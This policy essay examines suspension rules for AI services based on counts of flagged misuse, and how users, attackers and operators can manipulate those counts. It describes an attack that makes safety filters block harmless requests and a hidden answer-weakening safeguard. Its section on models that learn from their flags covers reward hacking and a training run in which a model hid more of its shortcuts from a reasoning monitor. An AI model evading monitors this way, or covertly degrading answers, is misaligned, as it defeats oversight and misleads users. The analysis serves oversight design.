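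No method removes the trade-off between false alarms and delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies CUSUM to a model's output as it appears, to detect when the model starts making things up. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the theoretical minimum average delay is about 1.3 tokens (words or parts of words). The study's trained CUSUM, which adds up evidence across tokens, took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases it caught, compared with 31 for a simple detector that judged each token separately.

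Small changes take much longer to detect. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) uses CUSUM in a system that chooses between companies hosting AI models, to detect when a provider's answers have become worse. The delay grows with the inverse square of the change, so a change half as large takes about four times as long to detect. This fits the textbook's figures fairly well, where CUSUM needs 10.4 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation and 38 to detect a shift of half that size.

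How much the delay matters depends on whether the service blocks flagged sessions in the meantime. If the classifier catches 59 misuses a day, the true number is about 66, or about 330 over a five-day delay. If the service blocks everything it flags, only about 33 of those succeed. Suspending the service then helps only by stopping misuse that the classifier misses, and the amount of that must be estimated from the misuse it catches.

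### Alarms in Microsoft's AI cloud services

Published false-alarm figures need careful reading because the term has at least two meanings. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm rate as the share of safe sequences, such as conversations, that a monitor wrongly flags. The invented classifier's rate would then be 0.1 percent. Other researchers measure false alarms as a share of all alarms, which would be more than 99 percent for the same classifier.

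Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, use the second meaning. They analysed hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024. One monitor they describe uses a rate rule with a sliding window. It marks a service as unhealthy and raises a high-severity incident if more than 4 percent of calls fail over the past 60 minutes. The monitor alerts engineers but does not suspend the service.

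| Services | False alarms among monitors' reports | False alarms among people's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 11.0 percent | 6.6 percent |
| Other cloud services | 3.8 percent | 4.8 percent |

Monitors were slightly more reliable than people on non-AI services but clearly less reliable on AI services. Chen and colleagues mainly blame oversensitive monitors, and note that a lower threshold or a shorter window could produce even more false alarms. Engineers had also adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of cloud service, and nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so the gap may have narrowed since.

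I think 11 percent is optimistic for a misuse rule, because these monitors detect technical failures, which are easier to recognise than misuse. The filters that look for misuse also break down. Of the severe incidents the researchers studied in detail, 3.8 percent were faults in content filters, which let harmful material through or blocked legitimate requests.

Of the severe incidents, 19.7 percent were real but ended without anyone fixing them, for example because the software retried and succeeded. A rule that suspended the service immediately and required a person to restart it would have turned some of these into longer outages. Waiting for a second bad window before suspending the service would avoid that but would slow the response to the other incidents.

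### ClinGuard's automatic loss of autonomy

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an automatic suspension rule, but nobody has yet used its design in live care. It puts a layer of checks around an AI agent that coordinates hospital work, such as arranging a patient's move to a nursing facility. The agent operates at one of three levels of autonomy. At level 0 it only drafts actions, at level 1 a person must approve each one, and at level 2 it carries out low-risk administrative tasks alone. If the monitored signals get worse, a circuit breaker automatically lowers the level and passes the remaining work to people.

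The design handles the problem of window length by working at two speeds. Signals from individual tasks, such as a failed delivery or a cluster of vetoed actions, take effect as they arrive, and the breaker is meant to respond within seconds. The design tracks patterns across many patients, such as worse results for one group, over a rolling window that is seven days by default. A CUSUM compares these patterns with a baseline from the period when the agent only drafted. Both kinds of signal can lower the agent's autonomy, but only the fast ones can stop an action already under way.

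Hospitals must set a new baseline whenever the model, the policies or the care procedure changes. This is the right response to classifier updates, but for a period after each change the slow signals have no reliable baseline. The design also raises an alarm if the checks start approving everything without a recent policy change, because the agent may have learned to satisfy the checks without doing the work properly. A rule that reacts only to high counts would miss this.

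In a bench test, a breaker based on the veto rate tripped within half a millisecond of its trigger condition being met, so the mechanism is fast enough. The test does not show how often the breaker would trip by mistake. In the main load test, ClinGuard approved none of the 674 proposals, partly because the patient records lacked required forms. A hospital where every proposal failed would have no normal veto rate from which to set a threshold.

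## How users and outsiders manipulate the count

People who know that a suspension rule exists may change what they send, either to stay under the threshold or to push the service over it. The calculations so far did not include this behavior and treated flags as random noise plus a little real misuse. What people can gain by manipulating the count depends mainly on whether the rule counts flags for the whole service or for each account.

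### Shared and individual counts

In the running example (an average of 1,009 flags a day against a threshold of 1,100), one more flagged request raises that day's chance of a suspension by about one in 4,000. A suspension would cut off everyone who uses the service, and the person who sent the request may already have an answer. A service-wide count therefore gives an individual almost no reason to stop misusing the service. It can limit the total damage, but the operator needs another way to discourage each person.

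A count for each account, like the former Chinese rule of five violations in a day, penalizes the person responsible. Whether that deters them depends on how much the account is worth to them. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models people who can either meet a requirement honestly or fake it and risk being caught. In the model, this risk affects their choice only through the probability of detection multiplied by the loss if caught. In one example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a report of assets at a cost of 0.2, and loses 2 if caught faking. With a 5 percent chance of detection, faking has an expected cost of 0.3, so the applicant fakes, but with a 40 percent chance the expected cost rises to 1.0 and the applicant earns the credential instead.

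A user banned from an AI service loses roughly the price of a replacement account. Suppose a prohibited answer is worth $20 to a user and a new account costs $5. If the ban comes after the answer, the user loses only $5 even if detection is certain, so the ban won't deter them however strict the threshold is. If a new account cost $100, because the operator checked identities or required a long paid subscription, a 20 percent chance of detection would be enough to offset the $20 gain.

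### Splitting cash deposits

Banks already work with a threshold of this kind. Since 1972, US financial institutions have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by Congress's audit agency. Some customers responded by breaking up large sums, which the law calls structuring. *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring*, guidance from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 at a time on several days.

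In 1987 the Treasury made banks add up a person's cash transactions over the day, including those at different branches. Section 5324(a) of Title 31 of the US Code, summarised in Federal Tax Crimes' *TIGTA Report on Civil Seizures for Structuring* (2017), also bans splitting a deposit to avoid the report, even if the money comes from a legal source. Wolters Kluwer's *"Structuring" and your obligations with respect to structuring* explains that the ban applies even if the customer never exceeds $10,000 at any one bank on any one day.

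None of this ended structuring. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024), a conference paper, reports a statistically significant rise in structuring after many cash businesses closed in spring 2020. The paper attributes the rise to criminals who had been mixing their cash with those businesses' takings and began splitting deposits when they no longer could.

The best measurement comes from cryptocurrency. Under international standards, exchanges should check the identity of customers who trade 1,000 dollars or euros or more, but some countries require checks on everyone. Nershi (2025), in *How strong are international standards in practice?*, collected trades from exchanges over about two months in 2020. She used the pattern of trades on either side of the 100 dollars or euros just below the threshold to estimate how many would normally fall in that range, then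 compared the estimate with the actual number.

| What the exchange had to check | Trades just below the line |
|---|---|
| Customers above the line | Mostly about two to eight times the expected number |
| All customers | No excess |
| Nobody | No excess |

Some trades, such as those between the cryptocurrency Ethereum and the yen, showed no excess below the line. But Nershi found that trades just below the line became more common on exchanges in the British Virgin Islands after a threshold took effect there, while unregulated exchanges showed no such change. The check was free and customers had to go through it only once, so even a mild consequence changed behaviour. The data can't show how many of these customers were criminals and how many just valued their privacy.

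This is fairly strong evidence that people will stay below a published individual threshold. It carries over to a per-account count of flagged requests, though the pile-up just below the limit would probably be less sharp, because an AI user can't be sure which requests a classifier will flag, while a depositor knows exactly how much cash they are depositing. The evidence hardly applies to a service-wide count, since no single user can see or control the total.

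The remedies would be harder to copy. A bank can add up one person's transactions only if it knows who the person is, and even then banks find it difficult. GAO found that some banks collect information on everyone who makes a cash transaction, while one large bank does so only from $500 and three others only from $10,000. An AI operator that wanted to add up one person's flags across accounts would have to identify its users, including the great majority who never break a rule.

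A ban on splitting can also hit the wrong people. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) that the tax authority had used the ban mainly against people and businesses with legal income. According to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, the money was legal in 91 percent of the 278 sampled investigations in which the inspector general could determine its source. An AI operator that punished accounts for staying just under a limit could make the same mistake. If four flags a day triggered a suspension, a security researcher who regularly drew three would look much like a misuser who deliberately stopped at three.

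### Setting off a suspension on purpose

A service-wide count does little to deter misuse, but it gives outsiders a new way to do damage. In the running example, 91 extra flagged sessions in a day, less than 0.01 percent of traffic, would raise the average to 1,100 and give an even chance of a suspension. About 170 would raise that chance to 99 percent. None of these sessions has to be dangerous, because false flags count the same as real ones. A competitor, an extortionist or an opponent of AI might find this useful.

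A rate rule offers no real protection, since 91 sessions barely change a total of a million. More sensitive rules are easier to abuse. The cumulative-sum rule from the previous section would trip after about ten days of 32 extra flags a day, and a single-event trigger needs just one convincing false flag. Narrowing the scope limits the damage but reduces the number of false flags needed to cause it. For the small feature with 10,000 sessions a day and a limit of 20 flags, ten extra flags would give an even chance of tripping the rule.

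Account lockouts have long had a similar problem. Many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords to stop people from guessing the password. Anyone who knows the username can lock the owner out by entering wrong passwords on purpose, so some sites slow down repeated attempts or lock the account only briefly. A lockout attack usually affects one account holder, but an attacker who triggered a service-wide suspension rule could lock out every user.

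Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) showed in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* that attackers can deny service to users by making safety filters reject harmless requests. Their strongest attack on Llama Guard 3, a filter whose inner workings are public, blocked more than 97 percent of users' requests. The attacker first had to tamper with the victims' software or with the model's training, so the attack affects only people whose systems the attacker has reached. With a service-wide count, it could also affect everyone else who uses the service. If a compromised app sent 100 sessions a day to the service in the running example and the filter flagged 97 of them, the app alone could bring the total to the threshold. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes a different attack on the guardrails of AI agents, which overloads the guardrail with work instead of causing false alarms.

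No one is publicly known to have gotten a large AI service suspended by deliberately flagging it, but flagging takes so little effort that the risk is still a serious objection to any rule that relies on an unverified count.

An operator could limit each account to one counted flag a day. An attacker would then need 91 accounts for an even chance of triggering a suspension. At $5 each, they would cost $455, which is probably much less than a day's suspension would cost the operator. At $100 each, the $9,100 total would discourage a prankster but not a well-funded rival. Cheap accounts therefore weaken both kinds of rule, because misusers can ignore a ban and attackers can easily trigger a service-wide suspension. The limit would also keep one person's repeated attempts out of the service-wide count, so the operator would still need a separate count for each account.

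### Secret and random thresholds

If people can manipulate a rule because they know its threshold, an obvious answer is to keep the threshold secret or change it at random. Tomašev and colleagues recommend both for their market of AI agents. The argument is old, and it depends on four premises that don't all hold for the same people.

The first is that people must know a limit to exploit it. This is largely true when users want to stay below the limit. If they know that the fifth flag in a day suspends an account, they know they can have four. But an attacker who wants to trigger a suspension mostly doesn't need to know the limit, because they can keep sending requests until the service goes down. Suppose the operator in the running example drew a new secret threshold each day from between 1,060 and 1,140. About 210 extra flags would almost guarantee a suspension whatever threshold was drawn,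 compared with 170 for a known threshold of 1,100. False trips would also increase from roughly one every 400 days to one every 100, because low thresholds add more false trips than high ones prevent.

The argument also depends on the operator being able to keep the secret. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues doubt this, since information can leak and outsiders can often learn a rule from its results. They model a contest in which one player publishes a classifier and the other changes their own features to get a better result, but only if that result is worth more to them than the effort or expense of changing. For example, if a school used the number of books at home to predict a child's success, parents might fill the house with unread books.

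Hardt and colleagues suggest designing the classifier with this response in mind, so that it still works when it is public. They tested the idea on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. Spammers can't remove a link to malware without defeating the message's purpose, so such a link is a better signal than something they can easily change. The new classifier did better than a standard one even when there was only a little gaming. For an AI service, this would mean counting signs that people misusing it can't remove without giving up their harmful goal. The researchers acknowledge that secrecy may still be necessary in some cases.

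Keeping a classifier secret can make it less accurate. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) define the "price of opacity" as the error rate when people have to guess the rule minus the error rate when they know it. Suppose a bank expects honest applicants to make small changes that bring them just over its cutoff. If the cutoff is secret, applicants have to guess it and many end up slightly short, so the bank rejects qualified applicants whom it would have accepted under a public rule. Even a good guess can cause many errors, because people who adjust tend to gather close to the cutoff. The bank also no longer knows how applicants will respond. The price can be negative, meaning that secrecy helps, but in experiments with loan data it was sometimes large, and secrecy could do the most harm to people with few social connections to learn from.

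Later theoretical work found similar problems when the rule changes over time. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), people can't see the current classifier and respond to an average of earlier ones, which raises the designer's worst-case number of mistakes. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) considers randomized rules. The designer's avoidable mistakes become rarer over time if people can see the outcome of each random choice, but in some cases they never become rarer if the outcomes stay hidden.

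These results hold only if the designer shares some interests with the people being assessed. A bank wants qualified applicants to succeed, and an AI operator wants a biology student to get an answer, but the operator shares no such interest with someone building a weapon. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger for the details of a weapons classifier than for a limit that mostly affects ordinary users.

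A third premise is that uncertainty makes people more careful. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) provides the best support for it. An employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks, but only the worker knows which is easier. Under a published pay formula, the worker concentrates too much on the easier task. If the employer instead announces that a random draw will decide which task earns more, a worker who dislikes risk does some of both as insurance, much as students revise the whole syllabus when they don't know the exam questions.

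Random pay can beat every transparent scheme that Ederer and colleagues consider, for example when the worker has only a slight preference between the tasks. But it always imposes extra risk, and a transparent scheme is better in any of these cases:

- The worker has no private knowledge about which task is easier.
- The worker doesn't mind risk enough to spread effort over both tasks.
- The employer gains too little from balanced effort.

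The main problem for AI services is the attitude to risk. An uncertain limit would mainly change the behaviour of a programmer who needs the account for work, because a misuser who can replace an account for $5 has little to fear from it. The two tasks also have no clear equivalent here, since the operator wants users to stop misusing the service, not to balance two kinds of effort.

Finally, honest users must lose less from the uncertainty than the operator gains. Suppose the operator replaces a fixed limit of five flags per account per day with a random limit from one to nine, which also averages five. A misuser with four flags then has a 44 percent chance of suspension instead of none, so the change works against people who count their flags. But an account with a single flag has a one-in-nine chance of suspension. If the roughly 1,000 false flags a day in the running example all fall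 on different accounts, the operator suspends about 111 honest users a day, compared with none under the fixed limit. With a classifier this imprecise, the random limit seems to harm honest users more than it helps the operator.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic used a form of secrecy when it released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Most of the model's special safeguards were visible. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model answered and the user was told. But if a request concerned advanced AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, Fable 5 gave a deliberately less effective answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

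The company had disclosed the policy in a 319-page safety document, and researchers noticed it within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". On June 10 Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). By June 11 it had revised the safety document, its *System Card* (2026), which now describes a visible switch to an older Opus model.

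*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation, which is close to the first premise above. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false flags. Anthropic then apologised, called this "the wrong tradeoff", and warned that users might see more false flags while it refined its classifiers.

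The reversal is good evidence that users strongly object to hidden treatment. The policy ended too soon for anyone to find out whether hiding the safeguard prevented gaming. Anthropic also published no figures for false flags before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how large the tradeoff was.

A secret suspension threshold would be much less deceptive than covertly weakened answers, because everybody can see when a service goes offline, whereas a Fable 5 user couldn't tell a weakened answer from an ordinary mistake. That user also can't report a false flag, so the operator loses useful information about its own errors. An operator could reasonably publish what it counts, the scope of a suspension and the conditions for a reset, while keeping some details of the classifier confidential. Hiding the service-wide threshold has little benefit, since an attacker hardly needs to know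 it.

### Honest users who stay away

Some honest users may avoid legitimate topics because they are afraid of being flagged, but nobody appears to have measured this for AI services. Many people have complained about the flags themselves. Goldman quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, describing Fable 5's safeguards as "a little too trigger-happy". Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls the visible filters quite sensitive and potentially frustrating. These complaints come from people who did ask their questions, so they don't show how many others decided not to.

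A service-wide count gives honest users almost no reason to hold back, for the same reason that it doesn't deter misusers. Under a per-account count, the people with the strongest reason to hold back are those who depend on their accounts and work near the forbidden topics, such as security researchers. Early data from Anthropic, quoted by Interconnects, showed that more than 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to a weaker model, so up to one session in twenty could have involved one. If each switch counted toward a personal limit, some researchers would reach it through ordinary work.

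The operator may have little reason to prevent this. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little checking, while a planner who cares about everyone's welfare prefers lighter penalties and more checking. Total welfare in the model is highest with just enough checking to deter gaming, because more checking mainly adds false accusations.

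Honest users who stay away would also distort the service-wide count. If a tenth of the false flags in the running example disappeared because cautious users stopped asking, the average would fall by 100. Caught misuse would then have to reach 200 a day, instead of 100, before the expected total hit the threshold. Meanwhile, the falling count would look like an improvement in safety.

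## How operators can keep the count low

A suspension rule would normally use figures from the company it can shut down. The operator trains the classifier, decides what counts as a violation, keeps the logs and pays the staff who review them. Users and researchers submit some reports, but Sidhu and colleagues find that laws and technical standards leave most of the monitoring to the companies that develop or deploy AI systems. A company that could lose millions of dollars from a day offline therefore has a motive to lower the count without reducing the harm, and many ways to do so.

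No AI company is publicly known to have done this, which isn't surprising, since no large service publicly runs under such a rule. Most of the methods don't require lying. They look like ordinary engineering or policy decisions, and some would be good decisions for other reasons.

### Changing the measurement

Suppose the operator in the running example (an average of 1,009 flags a day against a threshold of 1,100) makes its classifier less sensitive. False flags fall from 0.1 to 0.08 percent of harmless sessions, and the classifier catches 6 of the 10 daily misuses instead of 9. The average total drops to about 806 flags a day, of which 800 are false and 6 are correct. Recorded violations therefore fall by 20 percent, even though missed misuse rises from 1 case a day to 4.

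The company could defend this change in good faith because it falsely flags 200 fewer innocent users each day while missing only three more cases of misuse. That tradeoff may be fair for spam but terrible for nerve agents. An outsider who sees only the totals can't tell whether the company weighed the two effects or just wanted to stay online.

One remedy is to recalculate the threshold, which would fall to about 891 (three standard deviations above the new average), but the operator can manipulate the recalculation too. If it runs an oversensitive classifier during calibration, with a false-flag rate of 0.12 percent, the average rises to 1,209 and the threshold to about 1,313. The operator can then return to its ordinary classifier and keep the higher threshold. Running both classifiers over the same stored traffic would expose this, but the operator would have to keep users' conversations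 for longer.

Operators can reclassify flags after the classifier raises them. Sidhu and colleagues describe a triage stage, in which companies separate false alarms from genuine incidents and assign each incident a severity. In the running example, more than 99 percent of flags are false, so a reviewer is right to dismiss nearly all of them, and a few wrong dismissals are hard to notice. Operators can also lower the count earlier in the process by narrowing definitions. If an operator moves a type of request from "prohibited" to "dual use" and counts only prohibited requests, the total no longer includes flags for that type.

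An operator can also search less. Companies typically back up their real-time classifiers with slower monitors that periodically check stored logs for failures the classifiers missed. Running those monitors monthly instead of weekly saves money and delays or avoids some discoveries. Leaving part of the traffic unscanned, as happened on Anthropic's contractor platforms, has a larger effect. Operators can easily discourage people from reporting problems, too, for instance with a form that takes twenty minutes to fill in. Those reports matter because, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, a company may be unable to detect some widely spread harms unless the people affected report them.

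Under a rate rule, the operator can lower the rate without reducing the number of flags by adding harmless traffic. With 200,000 extra automated sessions that never trigger the classifier, 1,009 flags are spread over 1.2 million sessions, and the rate falls from about 0.10 percent to 0.084 percent. This works only if the extra traffic is flagged less often than normal traffic. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the new sessions too, they would add 200 flags and the rate would hardly change. A program that sends a fixed test message every few seconds would generate suitable traffic, and so might an autocomplete feature that the company has good commercial reasons to launch.

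The table shows how much real misuse it would take for the expected total to reach the threshold. The normal level is 10 cases a day. Each row assumes that misuse is spread evenly and that nobody adjusts the threshold to compensate.

| Change | Recorded flags a day | Real misuse a day needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,009 | 111 |
| A tenth of traffic goes unscanned | 908 | 247 |
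| Padded baseline, threshold of 1,313 | 1,009 | 348 |
| 200,000 clean sessions, rate rule at 0.11 percent | 1,009 | 356 |
| Reviewers dismiss a fifth of flags at random | 807 | 417 |
| Less sensitive classifier | 806 | 500 |

Small changes also add up. An operator that left a tenth of its traffic unscanned and dismissed a fifth of the remaining flags would not expect to reach the threshold until misuse hit about 586 cases a day. Two teams could each make one of these changes without intending to weaken the rule.

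### China's ceilings for accidental deaths

In 2004 China gave each province a "death ceiling" for each category of accidental death. Exceeding a ceiling hurt officials' chances of promotion. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, compared each province's reported deaths with its ceilings. In every category they found a sharp break in reported deaths at the ceiling, which they take as a sign of manipulation.

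The reasoning resembles Nershi's analysis of cryptocurrency trades. Small differences in a year's deaths are largely luck, so the distribution of honest totals should be smooth around the ceiling. Real effort could explain some of the break, since an official one death below the ceiling might close a dangerous mine for the rest of the year. But safety measures alone seem unlikely to produce a sharp break in every category.

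The programme may still have saved lives. Accidental deaths fell more in provinces that also gave municipal officials safety incentives, and Fisman and Wang suggest that incentives at different levels of government reinforce each other. But these incentives also give municipal officials a reason to adjust the figures, which could explain the larger fall. The break at the ceiling makes this explanation hard to dismiss.

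The conditions hold fairly well for an AI operator, which would report on itself, know the limit and its running total, and face a serious penalty for exceeding the limit. If anything, manipulation should be easier than with fatal accidents, which leave a body and a family, because the only record of a flagged request may be in the company's own log.

Fisman and Wang's test would be much harder to copy. They compared many provinces and several categories of death, whereas a service-wide rule covers only one service. In the running example, an honest operator should expect about one suspension in 400 days, and four or five days that end with between 1,080 and 1,099 flags. If the operator adjusted the figures to avoid that suspension, the published totals would look almost the same.

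### Reactor shutdowns

Operators of nuclear plants sometimes shut down a reactor very quickly, which the industry calls a scram. Instruments trigger some scrams automatically, and staff in the control room start others by hand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the number of unplanned scrams as one indicator of how safely a plant runs:

value = unplanned scrams in the past four quarters ÷ hours the reactor was running × 7,000

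Seven thousand hours is about a year of operation at 80 percent availability. The rule uses a rate whose denominator is hard to inflate, because a plant can't easily fake reactor running time. For an AI service, the nearest equivalent might be the number of paying accounts, which costs more to inflate than the number of sessions.

The numerator is the difficult part because a scram, or emergency reactor shutdown, is both a sign of trouble and the right response to it. Someone who hesitates over a necessary scram keeps the figure low but makes the plant more dangerous.

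The industry raised this fear long before the present indicator existed. In *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators*, Taylor (1989) sent the NRC's commissioners a letter from Zack Pate, head of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body. Pate had found that 37 of 61 recent NRC plant assessments mentioned automatic scrams, often pressing plants to reduce them. He warned that this pressure would eventually stop someone from starting a scram that the reactor needed. Plant staff had been slow to start manual scrams in several incidents since early 1988, but Pate conceded that nobody could directly attribute the delays to NRC pressure. The NRC's staff denied that they were generally misusing the indicators, though they planned to issue clearer guidance.

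Pate had better evidence about maintenance, because INPO's evaluators had checked one plant's repair records against their own inspection. An NRC regional office had pressed the plant for a smaller backlog of repair orders, and staff then became reluctant to file orders for defects they had found. An exceptionally large share of the defects the evaluators identified were missing from the repair system. However, this evidence comes from a single unnamed plant, and INPO wanted the NRC to rely less on figures like the backlog.

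In 2000 the NRC tried to remove the incentive to delay scrams. Its *RIS 00-021* (2000) describes the industry's proposed replacement indicator, which counted any unplanned shutdown completed within 15 minutes, whatever method the staff used. Thirteen plants tested it for six months. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-04* (2002), they reported the same eight scrams under the old and new definitions, so the two seemed equivalent.

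NRC staff then checked a separate database of events that plants had reported in 2000 and found that the new definition would probably have missed 13 of that year's 92 scrams. A simple clarification would have captured six of them, but the working group couldn't find a simple and effective one for the other seven. The NRC also concluded that the new indicator would not make anyone less reluctant to start a scram, and it kept the old one. *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026), a proposal from the industry's lobby group, confirms that manual scrams still count.

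People feared for decades that the count would lead somebody to withhold a necessary scram, but in these exchanges neither the industry nor the NRC identified a case. That is weak evidence of safety, since a person who hesitated for this reason would be unlikely to admit it. The finding about definitions is firmer. A change of wording that nobody intended as cheating would have removed about 14 percent of events. The same reduction would take the AI operator's average from 1,009 flags to about 866. The NRC noticed only because it could check a second set of records, which an AI service may not have.

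An AI suspension rule can partly avoid the scram problem by not counting protective actions. For example, if each of Fable 5's handovers to a weaker model counted toward a suspension, Anthropic would have a reason to make fewer of them. The rule could count the classifier's detections instead, but that helps only if the company can't reduce both detections and handovers by changing the same setting, and often a single classifier controls both.

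Disputes over wording continue after a definition is in place. Riti wants to abolish a companion indicator for scrams with complications. Four of the eight questions about definitions that plants had submitted to the NRC since 2022 were about that indicator. Most designs for an AI suspension rule would require judgements at least as fine as these within minutes.

### Models that learn from their flags

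The model's behaviour can adapt to the count, as the operator's can. Companies also use flagged events to train their models not to repeat what the monitor caught. If the monitor misses some violations, this training can make a model better at avoiding flags without improving its behaviour.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) describes an AI agent that receives a reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. Suppose completing the task within the rules earns 6 points, completing it by breaking a rule earns 10, and detection subtracts 20. If the monitor catches one violation in ten, breaking the rule earns 8 points on average, so training will favour it. Following the rules earns more only if the monitor catches more than one violation in five.

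Baum argues that an agent trained this way can come to treat safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what people want. Separate training in good behaviour may not fix this, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart may learn to follow the rules in only one of them. A better monitor helps, but further training can then make the agent better at evading that one too. This argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how often real training rewards violations in this way.

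Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), provides some direct evidence. It analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the model's written reasoning affected its reward. Over the run, words associated with "reward hacking" (taking shortcuts that score well without doing the task properly) became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of such shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

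As a rough calculation, if the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 89 openly discussed and 11 silent, a 26 percent rise would bring the total to 126, about 80 openly discussed and 46 silent. A monitor that counted openly discussed shortcuts would have recorded a 10 percent drop, and one that simply searched for telltale words would have recorded a 61 percent drop, even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

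In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them. It doesn't establish that the same happens when a company trains a model on flags from its public service, and one small run can't show how large the effect would be. But the mechanism requires only a reward that depends on what the monitor can see, and training on flagged events would provide one.

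Google's own remedy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, a policy that *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) illustrates with this run. An operator with a suspension rule could go further and keep the monitor that feeds the count out of training. It may then see a harmful behaviour in the count but be unable to use those examples to correct it. This separation is also hard to maintain. If engineers try several versions of a model and release the one with the fewest flags, they have selected for a low count even though no flag entered the training data.

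### Outside measurement and random audits

Plants report their own figures to the NRC every quarter, and inspectors regularly verify them, according to the NRC's *PI Summary*. The inspections also cover problems that the indicators can't measure.

The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) shows why they are necessary. When the NRC and the industry tested an indicator of radioactive releases on plants with known records, none of the six good performers crossed the first threshold, but neither did seven of the eleven poor performers. Across all the indicators, the NRC could generally distinguish poor plants from superior ones but had more trouble with plants near the average.

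The same document has a partial answer to padded baselines. The NRC set its first threshold at a value that about 95 percent of plants met. It rejected the average plus two standard deviations because a few very bad plants could have pulled that limit upward. An AI regulator could likewise set one threshold from the whole industry's data, so that no company could raise its own limit much by inflating its figures. But there are only a handful of large AI services, so "95 percent of operators" has little meaning, and their users and classifiers differ too much for a single number to suit them all.

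For an AI service, full independence would mean that an outside organisation runs a second classifier on the same traffic. This would counter most of the methods in the table, but it would also give that organisation access to hundreds of millions of private conversations and create a second copy of the weapons classifier that attackers could steal.

Auditing random conversations costs less but would achieve very little. In the running example, the original classifier misses about one misuse per million sessions and the less sensitive version misses four. An auditor who read 10,000 sessions would almost certainly find none in either case.

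Planted requests work better. An auditor could send 50 realistic dangerous requests from ordinary-looking accounts. The original classifier should flag about 45 of them and the less sensitive one about 30. If the pass mark were 39, the auditor would misjudge either classifier less than 1 percent of the time. The auditor would have to write convincing requests for dangerous help and keep the accounts secret, because an operator that recognised the accounts could apply stricter settings to them. 45 extra flags in one day would also use up half the margin between the average and the threshold, so the audit could help trigger a suspension unless the operator subtracted the planted flags.

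Audits, like account bans, deter gaming only if the penalty is large enough to make up for the low chance of detection. If a suspension would cost an operator $10 million and audits catch one in ten cases of gaming the count to avoid it, the penalty has to exceed $100 million. A penalty that large would be hard to justify for an honest mistake, such as a wrong setting that switches off logging, and an auditor often couldn't tell such a mistake from deliberate gaming.

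### Credit for reporting

In 1994, the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out a cheaper arrangement, in which a violator who confesses pays slightly less than the penalty they could expect, on average, if they kept quiet. In the example above, a company that keeps quiet has a one-in-ten chance of paying $100 million, or $10 million on average, so the charge for confessing could be $9.9 million. The company is better off confessing, the deterrent is almost as strong, and the auditors can spend their time on companies that haven't come forward.

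A suspension rule could encourage self-reporting by weighting violations differently. Each violation that the operator finds and reports would add one to the count, while a concealed violation that an outsider later discovers would add more. If outsiders discover one in five concealed violations, each discovered violation must add more than five to the count for reporting to be the better choice. Without real outside detection, no weight is large enough, so self-reporting can reduce the number of audits but not replace them.

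Giving extra weight to outsiders' discoveries would also help people who want to trigger a suspension on purpose. Someone who needed 91 false flags to get an even chance of a suspension would need only 19 if each one counted five times. The operator would have to verify outside reports before counting them, which would slow the rule down and give the decision back to the company.

Self-reporting also misses violations that the operator never looked for. Pate raised a version of this problem in 1989, when he warned that judging plants by their reports of equipment failures would penalise the most conscientious reporters. A company that searches thoroughly and reports everything would accumulate a higher count than a rival that barely looks. A regulator could require a minimum amount of searching, but it would then have to measure how much each company searches.

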